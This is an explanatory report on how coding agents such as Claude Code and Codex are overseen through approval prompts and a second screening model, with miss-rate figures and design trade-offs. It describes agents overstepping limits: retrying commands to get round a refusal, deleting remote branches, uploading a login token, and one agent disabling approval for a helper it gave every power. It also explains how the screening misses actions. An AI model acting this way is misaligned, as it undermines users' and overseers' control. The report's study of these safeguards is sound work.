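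This is the developers' strongest evidence that constant prompts make approval meaningless. But the testers were not protecting their own work, so they may have had less reason to be careful than real users. The testers also caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, which suggests that people would be a weak backup for it. People who saw far fewer prompts might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

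Many users choose to skip approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with about 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

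Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much like a move from verified to supervised autonomy. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who were unhappy with the agent may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions.

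Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Only 11% of these stops were requests for approval or confirmation, while 35% offered a choice between approaches. Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments. A developer can easily change this behaviour. For example, auto mode now nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

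The same study suggests that a narrower minimum, requiring approval only for irreversible actions, would interrupt people much less. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This rule would produce about eight approval prompts per thousand actions.

### Letting a second model screen the actions

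Anthropic chose a different solution. In August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and auto mode has since become the standard starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Leaving out some exceptions, each action goes through these steps:

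1. The software applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project go ahead, apart from changes to certain protected files.
3. A second model, called the classifier, reviews everything else, including most shell commands.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer method or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user.

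If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action does not run and Claude carries on with the rest of the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier also interprets approvals narrowly. The user has to name the branch when approving a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, so "you can force-push" is not enough. The approval normally covers one action.

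OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside a restricted area of the computer. If the second model refuses a command, the acting model still has to respect the refusal. In tests that began just after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did.

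Screening of this kind treats human help more as something to minimise than as a requirement. Anthropic had to weigh interruptions against missed dangers when it designed the system, though the classifier itself does not calculate the value of the user's time. A quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

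Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. On these figures, over 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through an extra 0.1 dangerous actions, or roughly 7,800 needless blocks avoided for each extra miss. That is worthwhile if a miss does less than 7,800 times as much harm as a needless block. This is probably true when a miss loses an afternoon of work, but perhaps not when it loses a company's customer database.

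Some minimum protections still apply, including deny rules and the protection for critical directories. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve. The ban is absolute, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under it. Likewise, throughout auto mode, software outside the acting model enforces every block, but a learned model that can make mistakes decides when to block.

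### How often the screening fails

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%, mainly because the tests contain very different actions.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Invented attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| The commands planted in the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
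| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios in managing computer systems | 81% |

The 52 real actions are the most relevant to ordinary use, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise force-pushing.

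Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the independent test that produced the highest figure. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits inside the project, which are never sent to the classifier. Anthropic allows such edits because users can normally review and undo them afterwards, but a file can also control a live system. To catch these changes, Anthropic would have to send more edits to the classifier, which would add delay and needless blocks. Improving the classifier alone would not catch them.

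Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours screening, but users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not give the rate of harm in all sessions.

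Both comparisons with people measure auto mode against typical users, who approve nearly everything. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Damage without effective approval

Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one incident, Claude misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In an example Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent found remote branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

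Anthropic designed auto mode partly in response to such cases. Its classifier does not count a vague request as permission for a mass deletion. Anthropic later added a check for unsaved changes, so that the classifier has information about what a destructive command would discard.

Even the exact command a user asked for can have hidden destructive effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two test tasks in which auto mode allowed such a command. In one, a deployment tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. A person who read only the command would probably have approved either one too.

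*Shall We Approve?* addresses this by running the command in an isolated copy first and showing the approving model what changed. For the database, the trial run showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update it needed. Approval still typically took about three seconds, plus half a second for the trial run of an allowed command. Trial runs work well for files and databases, but they cannot show how a customer will react to an email.

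An agent may also weaken the approval system itself. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in a simulation, and its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour. In one, the user had asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Without asking the user, Astra gave the helper every available power across the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for the helper's individual actions. Claude Code treats its own settings as protected files to guard against something similar. In auto mode, an attempt to change them normally goes to the classifier, even if the user has written a rule that allows the edit.
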